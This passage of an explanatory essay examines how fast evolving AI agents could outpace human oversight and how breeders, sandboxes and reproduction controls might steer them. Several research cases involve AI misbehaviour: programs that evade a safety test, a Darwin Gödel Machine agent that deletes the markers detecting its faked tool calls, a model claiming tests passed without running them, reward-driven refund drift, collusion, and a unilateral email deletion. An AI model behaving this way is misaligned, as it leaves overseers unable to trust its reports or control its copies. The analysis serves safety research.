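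Some agents already keep what they acquire. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also update the underlying model without resetting the environment, so reviewers have no natural break between generations in which to check the changes. Luc Steels, who co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

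Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much difference this could make. Each agent in their model takes one of two actions. In each generation, a random event shared by the whole population decides which action lets agents reproduce. A lineage whose members always take the same action will eventually die out. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members taking each action matches the probability that the action succeeds.

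The environment then changes, and the first action's probability of success rises from 40 to 60 percent. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already takes this action 60 percent of the time. The others still take it 40 percent of the time. If p is the new probability and f is the share of the whole population that takes the action, the population loses

R = p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

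in expected logarithmic growth per generation. This loss is about 0.081 at first and zero once f equals p.

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed and the adapted lineage has to outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the result on. Under agent-directed evolution, they create variants of themselves before they learn. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best one. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories and recorded how long it took to remove 99 percent of the initial loss:

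| Mechanism | Generations, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 |

(The 145 matches the earlier example only by coincidence.) At three months per generation, these times range from 36 years for Darwinian evolution to about a year for agent-directed evolution with ten variants.

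Darwinian evolution is slow in this model mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, and without it the population never adapts, because there is no mutation. Agents that learn don't depend on such a lineage, but their learning has to be reasonably effective. When it closes only 1 percent of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. As slow learners improve, the adapted lineage's advantage shrinks, so selection weakens before learning has achieved much.

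The comparison probably overstates the speed of agent-directed evolution, because every variant in the main model moves in the right direction and the evaluator always recognises the best one. In practice, finding such changes and testing them correctly is most of the difficulty. The figure of 6.2 generations is better read as what an agent could achieve with good proposals and a perfect evaluator.

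Some systems use language models instead of random mutation to propose changes, which makes each change more likely to help. AlphaEvolve does this, as do several systems that *Evolutionary, Neural, or LLM-Driven Heuristic Generation?* describes. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's changes helps, compared with one in ten million random changes. A thousand agents using the model would then find improvements as often as ten million agents that mutate at random, though each of the model's attempts would take more computing time.

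A lineage can also take a working part from another lineage, as bacteria do when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this with AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Developers already merge models and share adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a model does. An agent might do the same for itself. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors suggest that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for them and add it.

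Borrowing a part works only if it still functions in its new place, and evolution often produces designs whose parts depend heavily on one another. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* reports that simulated evolution usually moves away from modular designs, even when it starts with one, because connections between modules often improve performance. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Jeff Clune and colleagues in which neural networks evolved for performance alone were not modular and adapted slowly to new environments. When Clune's team also selected for fewer connections, the networks became modular and adapted faster.

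The environment can have a similar effect. *Facilitated Variation* found that when goals change but keep sharing the same subproblems, evolution produces genomes in which small mutations cause large, potentially useful changes. This prepares a lineage for new goals that resemble old ones. Agents that borrow public code have an easier start, because people wrote much of it in reusable pieces.

### Testing, computing power and physical construction

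Finding out which variants are better often takes longer than making them. In Lo and Zhao's model, adding variants always reduces the number of generations needed for adaptation, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Adaptation takes 3.7 generations with twenty variants, only slightly fewer than with ten. If each variant uses 5 percent of the resources needed for a generation's learning, using five variants minimizes the total resources needed.

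Extra variants also take more time unless the agent can test them in parallel. According to Lo and Zhao, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked simultaneously in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They found a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 writing it out and verifying it in the proof-checking language Lean. Most goals are harder to check. For example, testing whether an agent can run a business for a month takes a month unless a simulation is good enough to replace the test.

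Tests for rare failures are especially slow. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that people will have to judge complex evolved systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can rule out rare catastrophes. If an agent fails disastrously in one situation in a million, testers need about three million random situations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At one second per test, this takes 35 days on one machine.

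Safety testing slows evolution only if agents have to pass it before they reproduce. In an ecosystem where survival determines which agents reproduce, they do so whether or not testing is finished.

Computing power limits how many agents can run and how thoroughly each can be tested. A thousand processors can give 24,000 agents a one-hour test each day, but only 1,000 agents a one-day test. Farmer and Belin regarded hardware as a smaller obstacle than software, whose progress they found much harder to predict. They estimated that computing power was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so even a thousandfold error in their estimate of the brain's computing power would shift their forecast for brain-like hardware by only twenty years. A takeover can still happen when computing power is fixed, because it depends only on relative fitness.

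Physical machines are slower still. If a robot takes a day to build and a week to test, 145 generations take just over three years, assuming the workshop can build the whole population in parallel. Simulation avoids most of this delay, but skipping physical tests is risky. Some of Lipson and Pollack's robots crawled much shorter distances in reality than in simulation.

### When people can no longer keep up

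People lose oversight of a trait if it spreads too far before they can notice it, understand it and respond. In the example with a 10 percent advantage, suppose they notice the variant when it makes up 1 percent of the population. By then, 97 of the 145 generations have passed, and 48 remain until it makes up half. That leaves two days if a generation takes one hour, or 12 years if it takes three months.

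Even if monitoring detected the variant at 0.01 percent, when it is a hundred times rarer, the remaining time would only double. Automated monitors could detect it sooner, but people might still need weeks to work out what it does, especially if its code is as tangled as evolved designs tend to be. They also have to know which changes matter. Rana and Singh recommend that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and model merges, which would at least let an investigator trace when a trait appeared and which agents inherited it.

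In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks that defenders would usually catch up with AI systems that escape human control. His closest comparison is with computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but security experts adapt long before it infects every computer, and neither side has won permanently in decades. He expects the same with escaped AI systems, partly because people could use well-behaved ones to hunt them. In his view, an escaped AI would threaten human survival only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

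Computer viruses are a reasonable objection to treating every escape as a catastrophe, but they are weak evidence about very fast evolution. Farmer and Belin noted in 1990 that viruses evolve mainly through human programmers, because random changes almost always break them. Boudry mentions that some viruses now alter their own code, but the contest has mostly been between the people who write viruses and the people who defend against them. He also argues that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless someone programmed it in, but at one hour per generation, two thousand generations take about twelve weeks.

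Nobody knows whether evolving AI would reach such a pace. Müller and colleagues say that self-accelerating feedback makes any forecast of the timescale uncertain. Lo and Zhao's model leaves this feedback out, since its agents never get better at learning or searching. Most of the model's parameters are also illustrative, so it can be used to rank the mechanisms but not to predict when oversight would be lost.

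Selection can also be slow, even among programs. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after people lift restrictions on AI, the population typically needed 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to its new long-run behaviour. This is 12 to 45 human generations if each human generation spans 50 AI generations, but only 25 to 92 days if an AI generation takes one hour.

People can keep control of a fast process if they can pause it. Tierra's parasites evolved far faster than Ray could have analysed them, but he could stop the computer and study the saved programs for as long as he liked. Experimenters can also schedule pauses in advance, so that they don't have to notice a problem before they stop. If they halted the one-hour process for a week after every 40 generations, the variant would take 27 days to reach half the population instead of six, and they would have three weeks to examine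 it. Lo and Zhao suggest slowing or suspending self-improvement when it outpaces safety assessment, which requires that somebody can still stop all the copies.

Without that ability, people can lose control of even a slow process. At three months per generation, they could notice the variant when it made up 1 percent of the population, study it for 12 years and understand it completely, and it would still take over.

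## Steering evolution by choosing which agents reproduce

People who control reproduction can stop a harmful variant by not copying it. They can also shape a population by repeatedly scoring the agents and copying the best ones. Animal breeders work this way, and one long experiment bred animals specifically for friendliness toward people.

### Foxes and dogs

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He suspected that selecting for tameness alone could produce the floppy ears and piebald coats of many domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure, which Trut's group continued after Belyaev died in 1985.

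Once a month, an experimenter offers each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, every fox gets a grade. Foxes that flee or bite get the lowest grade, those that put up with handling get the middle one, and those that wag their tails and whine get the top one. By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimper for attention and lick people. Typically only 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. The foxes get no training and little human contact, because the team wants to select for inherited tameness.

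Elite foxes made up 2 percent of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and 10 percent of the seventh, according to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*. Trut gives 18 percent for the tenth generation, 35 percent for the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

The usual formula for such experiments is the breeder's equation, R = h²·S, where R is how far the population's average moves in one generation, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and S is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the population's. Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to people. On a bell curve, the top 5 percent of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20 percent of females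 about 1.4. Averaging the two gives an S of about 1.7, and with an h² of 0.35, R is about 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

The foxes changed more slowly than this. If "elite" means above a fixed point on the curve, the rise from 2 to 18 percent is about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, and the later rise is 0.1 or less. One likely reason is that the team kept crossing in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding. Still, selecting with one simple test changed the foxes' behaviour a lot in a few decades.

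The experiment's critics mostly object to what people have concluded from it. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes to farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s and the animals were already unusually friendly. Belyaev therefore made existing genes for tameness more common, rather than taming a wild species in ten generations. Most of the physical changes also appeared in Canada first, so Lord and colleagues reject the experiment as proof that tameness brings floppy ears and other physical changes with it. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but considers their criteria for a domestication trait too strict. Both papers' arguments are compatible with the result that matters for control, and Lord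 and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ from the others in heritable ways.

The Canadian history does suggest, though, that selection only works if there are some suitable variants to start from. Belyaev's institute also tried wild river otters, but few of them bred in captivity, and the researchers stopped.

Dogs are a bigger success but weaker evidence. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* notes that people domesticated them from grey wolves at least 15,000 years ago, but nobody knows how deliberate the early stages were. Trut mentions that wolves may have domesticated themselves by moving into a new niche near humans. She also points out that natural selection would have continued whatever people intended.

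It is also unclear how deep such changes go. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, domestication mostly changes how easily behaviours are triggered and leaves the underlying motives alone. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of humans, the birds became calmer and explored less, but they were still just as motivated to perch and dust-bathe. An agent bred to be pleasant to people might similarly keep any motive that the selection test did not cover.

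### Programs that passed the test

The fox test has an important advantage because a fox that behaves tamely whenever a person is near is exactly what the breeder wants. In software, an agent can easily score well without doing what its designer intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who had mostly told them as jokes at conferences.

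In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could walk. He scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, but this produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He solved this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring. Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping. He first rewarded the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some populations evolved into motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air, raising the score nearly tenfold.

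GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One task was to fix a program that sorted lists incorrectly. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores.

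Charles Ofria's case is the most relevant to control because he was trying to keep a trait out of a population. He was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates in Avida, the platform for self-copying programs, and did not want them to evolve faster copying. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise.

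The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test, then multiplied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so a program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

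These programs were not aware of being tested. Ofria deleted the fast copiers that his test could detect, and the ones it could not detect reproduced. Among more capable agents, penalties can similarly favour those that only appear to comply.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often selection goes wrong, although they think this kind of mismatch is probably the most common surprise in the field. In most of the stories, the researcher notices the problem and fixes it by changing the score, which was fairly easy when selection for jumping had produced a tower.

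### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) bred coding agents that write their own mutations. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so they tested the rewritten agents instead.

Each agent is a language model plus the code around it, such as its tools, prompts and workflow. The model stays fixed and the code evolves. The first agent can only run commands and view or overwrite files. From there the system repeats four steps:

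1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to create a child.
3. The system tries the child on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
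4. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

A run of 80 children on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, took about two weeks, or roughly one child every four hours. The agents evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their model, but in the runs on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, they were tested with o3-mini.

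| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

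The scores are low by current standards, but the last four rows are good evidence that the agents did more than memorise one benchmark. Many of the improvements were sensible engineering, like replacing a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Progress tapered off when the first agent wrote all the changes. There was also less progress when the system kept only the latest working agent, because one bad change then hampered everything after it. The best agent's ancestry includes two drops in performance, as does the Avida lineage that evolved EQU.

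This is a breeder scenario in which a script chooses the parents. People wrote the benchmark and the selection rule, and the agents could not edit either. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and recorded all changes. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents.

Zhang and colleagues did find cheating when they changed the goal to honesty. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and a fake result. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed without running any. They tried to evolve agents without this fault. Their software inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

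Over 150 iterations, one lineage made real progress. It improved the detection of fake calls and then tried methods such as removing them from the output, and agent 96 scored 1.67. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The fake calls continued, and the check could no longer detect them.

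The edit looks like routine tidying. According to a comment in the new code, it stores the records in a structured format instead of as text markers. It may not have been an attempt to deceive anyone, but the score was perfect either way, and that makes an agent a likely parent. The code that checked for fake calls was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when the code wasn't hidden, so hiding it helps, but it didn't prevent agent 114's edit.

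*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides evolution by the performance of clades (an agent and its descendants), which should help with lineages that get worse before they get better. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a problem, so, like Continual Harness, it leaves no natural break for a review.

### Drift in agents that learn on the job

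The Darwin Gödel Machine used a score for honesty in only one experiment. Scores usually measure performance, and two recent studies examined what happens to safety when they do. Most of the agents in these studies pass what they learn on to their later selves instead of competing to reproduce, so the results are more relevant to inheritance than to natural selection.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. For memory, they let SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. For workflow, they used a program called AFlow, which searched for better ways to organise the model Qwen2.5-72B on coding tasks and kept the best performer after 20 iterations. They then gave both systems requests for harmful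 code, before and after the changes and again after adding a short cautionary instruction:

| System | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

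The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step favored detailed answers, which are the dangerous ones when the request is to write malware.

Models that trained themselves also became less safe, even when the training data they generated contained nothing harmful. With one such method, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one small model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to only 62.75 percent, still below its rate before self-training.

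Memory could change behaviour more suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved stably until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was giving refunds because they had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases with histories of this kind. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the pattern to different degrees. Several acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases, but none of the models did so without the memories.

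The results for tools are less informative about drift because the tests have no earlier measurement for comparison. They show that the agents were careless to begin with. Agents created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, and the most careful model rejected only 7.3 percent of outside code with hidden malicious parts. Telling that model to check for safety first raised its rejection rate to 69 percent.

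*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experience can undo training. Its first experiment used mathematics problems and an optional coding tool. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and awarded 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

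Han and colleagues trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool. One learned from pairs of good and bad responses (a method called DPO), the other from rewards for correct answers and for tool use (GRPO). The models then worked through easy problems and kept a history of their results. This is how they did on hard problems before the first round and after the fifth:

| Model | Tool use | Accuracy |
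| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The two trained versions began ahead of the untrained one and ended slightly behind it. They clearly lost trained behaviour, but calling this a loss of alignment overstates the result, because skipping a calculator is a bad habit rather than a sign of bad motives.

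In the second, more relevant experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decide whether to collude. If enough of them do, every colluder's capital grows by 20 percent, and if too few do, every colluder loses 20 percent. Agents that don't collude keep what they have. An agent therefore expects to gain by colluding whenever it thinks success is more likely than not, and seeing others succeed makes it think so. When success required four colluders, training against collusion had reduced the collusion rate from 76.8 percent to 57.1 percent with DPO and 35.7 percent with GRPO, but the rate rose again over three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, the early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost zero.

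So drift depends on what the environment rewards. In a third experiment, on bargaining, models with DPO training stuck to their assigned roles for all six rounds, while untrained models and GPT-4.1-mini strayed more and more. How easily a breeder can undo drift also depends on where it is stored. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, only the history in the models' prompts changed after training, not their weights, and a breeder can delete that history. To undo a change in the weights, the breeder would need a saved earlier copy of the model.

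### Creativity and control

These breeders all knew roughly what they were selecting for, but people running an open-ended search often don't. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this makes steering indirect, more like regulating an economy than designing a product. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that are useful for weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on, and the society probably never gets the technology. They don't claim to know what level of control between these extremes is best.

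They see some hope in shaping agents that have already evolved, as people did with dogs and foxes. Their counterexamples are attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems. "Killer bees" came from an effort to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Selective breeding works only while people control which animals reproduce, as they do with caged foxes but not with the toads in Queensland.

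Steering would be easier if evolution gave the same result every time. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were replayed, human-level intelligence would probably not appear again. Ecoffet and colleagues call the evidence nuanced, and experiments support that description. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving separately since 1988. All twelve evolved to grow faster in their laboratory conditions, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that when they restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again mainly in populations restarted from later samples, apparently because the bacteria had by then acquired mutations that made it possible.

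Results from digital evolution are similar. In Avida, only some populations evolved the logic function EQU under identical rewards, and the Core War runs converged in behaviour but not in code. Strong, steady selection seems to make broad outcomes fairly predictable, while rare innovations seem to depend on each population's history.

This limits what trial runs can show. If a dangerous ability evolves in one run out of twelve, someone who runs the process five times in a sandbox before using it for real has about a 65 percent chance of never seeing the ability. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying a search partway through and running the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. This is easy to do with software, and it would at least show which results are repeatable.

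Another difficulty is that a breeder has to run an agent to score it. The risk is acceptable with a fox that might bite, but some agents could do serious harm during the test. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark in which a search has to find good solutions of certain kinds without ever producing good solutions of forbidden kinds. They also note that having people score every agent is too expensive at scale, so a model of human preferences might have to do it. Selection would then favor agents that the model scores highly, with the same risk of cheating as before.

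*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that these problems need to be solved before deployment. The position paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a single safety test means little for a system that keeps changing. If overseers approve an agent because its expected harm is below some threshold, a later agent can still exceed that threshold. The paper also argues that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two always makes the third worse.

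The point about one-time tests is convincing, and the experiments by Shao and colleagues support it. The argument from unpredictability is weaker. Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires an open-ended system to be learnable as well as novel, so observers who keep watching get better at predicting it. Unpredictability is therefore a reason for pessimism only if the system changes faster than observers can learn to predict it. Novelty also need not be harmful, since a program that invented new chess problems forever could satisfy the definition without hurting anyone.

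The triangle is unproven, and its strict form has counterexamples. Hiding the checking code from the Darwin Gödel Machine reduced cheating, and it is hard to see how that would have made the search slower or less creative. The paper's real-world cases are also not very open-ended. In one, an assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw deleted emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, a memory failure that any long-running agent could have.

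Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperation without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled experiment may not last elsewhere and can also spread failures, as the collusion experiment illustrates. Others think that open-ended systems are too hard to constrain, or that caution would delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety research, not broad limits on development. This is more moderate than the paper's opening demand to address the risks "before further development".

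Their practical proposals are modest and mostly sensible. One is to limit how much each new agent may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up. Another is to have automated monitors that are cheap to run screen everything and pass suspicious cases to people. A breeder could adopt both now, though they would slow evolution somewhat, as long as no agent can reproduce without the breeder's approval.

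## Keeping control of reproduction

When agents can reproduce without approval, a breeder's scores no longer determine which of them spread. Deleting a harmful agent achieves little if it has already left copies elsewhere, and its descendants may fail a safety test that the original passed. Rana and Singh therefore want assessors of AI systems to add the question "Can this system become a lineage?"

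People who control agents' reproduction still need to control individual agents. One agent could shut down a hospital's computers without copying itself, and Cadotte (2026) notes in *Evolutionary AI Control* that agents can harm people even while they reproduce within the rules. Controlling reproduction does limit how far a mistake can spread. Breeders who overlook a dangerous variant can stop copying it as soon as they find out, but if the variant copies itself, they have to find every copy.

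### When a lineage can persist on its own

To persist without human help, agents have to copy everything their offspring need and find somewhere for the offspring to run. Software needs computing power, while robots need materials and a way to assemble them. Each copy must also leave more than one working successor, on average, before somebody deletes it or its money runs out.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the biologist Joshua Lederberg predicted that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay argues that this can't happen until computers replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it.

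A program probably doesn't have to be completely independent of people to escape their control over its reproduction. A program that rents a server depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, much as a virus depends on its host's cells, but none of those people has decided that the program should reproduce. Control depends on whether the people who keep a lineage going know that they are doing so and can refuse.

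Mathematicians model the survival of a lineage as a branching process. Let R be the average number of working successors that each copy leaves. If R is below 1, the lineage eventually dies out. If R is above 1, it may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it keeps growing until it runs short of resources.

For example, if a copy sets up a new working copy every 12 days on average and runs for an average of 10 days before somebody deletes it, R is 10/12, or about 0.83. One escaped copy then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) = 6 copies in total, counting itself, before the lineage ends.

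If copies last 10 days and need only 8 days to set up a new one, R is 1.25. With random timing, a lineage that starts from one copy dies out with probability 1/R, or 80 percent. In the other 20 percent of cases it grows, doubling about every 28 days. After ten independent escapes, the chance that at least one lineage persists is about 89 percent. Defenders could bring R back below 1 by finding copies sooner. If copies lasted only 5 days, R would be about 0.63.

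Keeping R below 1 does not always keep numbers low. Cadotte considers a population of authorised agents that occasionally produce unauthorised copies. If they produce ten such copies per generation and R is 0.83, the number of unauthorised copies levels off at about 60. If the authorised population keeps growing, that number grows too, although each unauthorised lineage eventually dies out.

Testing lineages separately can also miss growth that occurs only when they interact. One kind of agent might be good at paying for servers and another at avoiding deletion. If each agent leaves an average of 0.6 successors of its own kind, either kind would die out alone. But if each agent also helps the other kind leave an average of 0.6 extra successors, the combined population grows by 20 percent per generation.

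Alternating between two rules can let a population grow even when either rule alone would end it. For example, one rule might let each agent on a laptop place two copies on servers but block all copying from servers, while a second rule does the reverse. Under either rule alone, the population is gone within two generations. If the rules alternate and the agents start where the first rule allows copying, the population doubles every generation.

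A self-copying program can escape its author's control without evolving. In 1988, the student Robert Morris released one that spread to thousands of computers on the early internet. He made it check whether a computer already had a copy running, but about one time in seven it installed itself anyway, and the extra copies overloaded the machines.

### Sealed environments

The simplest safeguard is to run evolution in an environment that programs can't escape. Tierra was unusually well contained because its programs are written in the language of a simulated computer, so their code does nothing on an ordinary machine. Agents built on language models lack this barrier because they write ordinary code for ordinary operating systems. That ability is a large part of their usefulness, but it also means that what works inside the test environment will often work outside it.

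The Flemish academy of sciences (KVAB), of which Steels is a member, supports evolution inside a well-defined "sandbox". Its *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026) calls this an interesting way to find solutions that people would not easily find. The academy warns about evolution in the wild, where no one sets limits or removes the bad variants.

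But people who evolve something useful in a sandbox usually want to take it out. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the same research, asks whether a system might trick its users into thinking it is safe until they release it. Even a system that cannot plan could get past a test, as Ofria's fast-copying programs did, because testing systems before release selects for whatever passes the test.

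Sealing agents off also makes them less useful. Rana and Singh list browsers, cloud resources, robots and institutions' workflows among the ways that agents can affect the world. Few people would pay for an agent with none of these, even though it would be easy to contain.

### A single place to reproduce

In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots cannot make more robots without a formula that their manufacturer keeps, and one of the humans burns it. The robots still kill almost everyone, but without the formula they begin to die out. *The Next Evolution*, which reviews early writing about self-reproducing machines, finds that only Čapek seriously considered human control of robots' reproduction. Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal thought people could probably keep control only by giving up technological development.

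Ágoston Eiben and colleagues propose a practical version of Čapek's formula in *Robot Evolution*: a reproduction centre. Besides testing finished robots, its staff could inspect each new genome and build robots only from those that pass a safety test.

Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that evolving robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but they suggest a second barrier, a vital ingredient whose supply people control. They consider it more realistic that robots would evolve to stop sharing their operating data. Their partial solution is a compulsory recorder, like the one in an aeroplane. Another option is to give the robots values that make them content to reproduce only through the centre. But evolution can change those values too, so the centre would have to check them in every new robot.

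The staff may be the weakest point. People might give extra energy, or permission to reproduce, to robots that happen to have big eyes or make appealing sounds, and an operator who has grown fond of them might not press the kill switch. Features that people like would then spread without the robots needing to plan it. Some people might also conclude that evolving robots are a form of life and that shutting down their evolution is wrong.

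According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry count the human desire for affection and attention among the weaknesses that language models can exploit. Even someone who controls every copy of a chatbot may find it hard to withdraw if millions of people are attached to it.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has something like a reproduction centre, because it can count the running copies and stop them. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with suitable hardware can make more copies. Rana and Singh recommend "signed and revocable" agents, which carry a cryptographic signature that their developer can cancel. Cancelling the signature works only on computers that check it.

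A company can also control its model without controlling the lineages that use it. If an agent opens a new session with the same model and passes on its notes, the offspring is mostly a text file. To the company, this may look like ordinary customer use.

### Copying without errors

A different approach lets machines multiply but prevents them from evolving. In von Neumann's design, a machine follows a stored description to build its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring. If the copy contains an error, all later generations can inherit it. Error correction repairs the copy or discards it before the offspring can use it.

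The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, began drafting guidelines for microscopic self-copying machines in 1999. It recommended that replicated information be free of errors, and that any device carrying its own blueprint encrypt it so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A faulty copy then fails to work, instead of working slightly differently.

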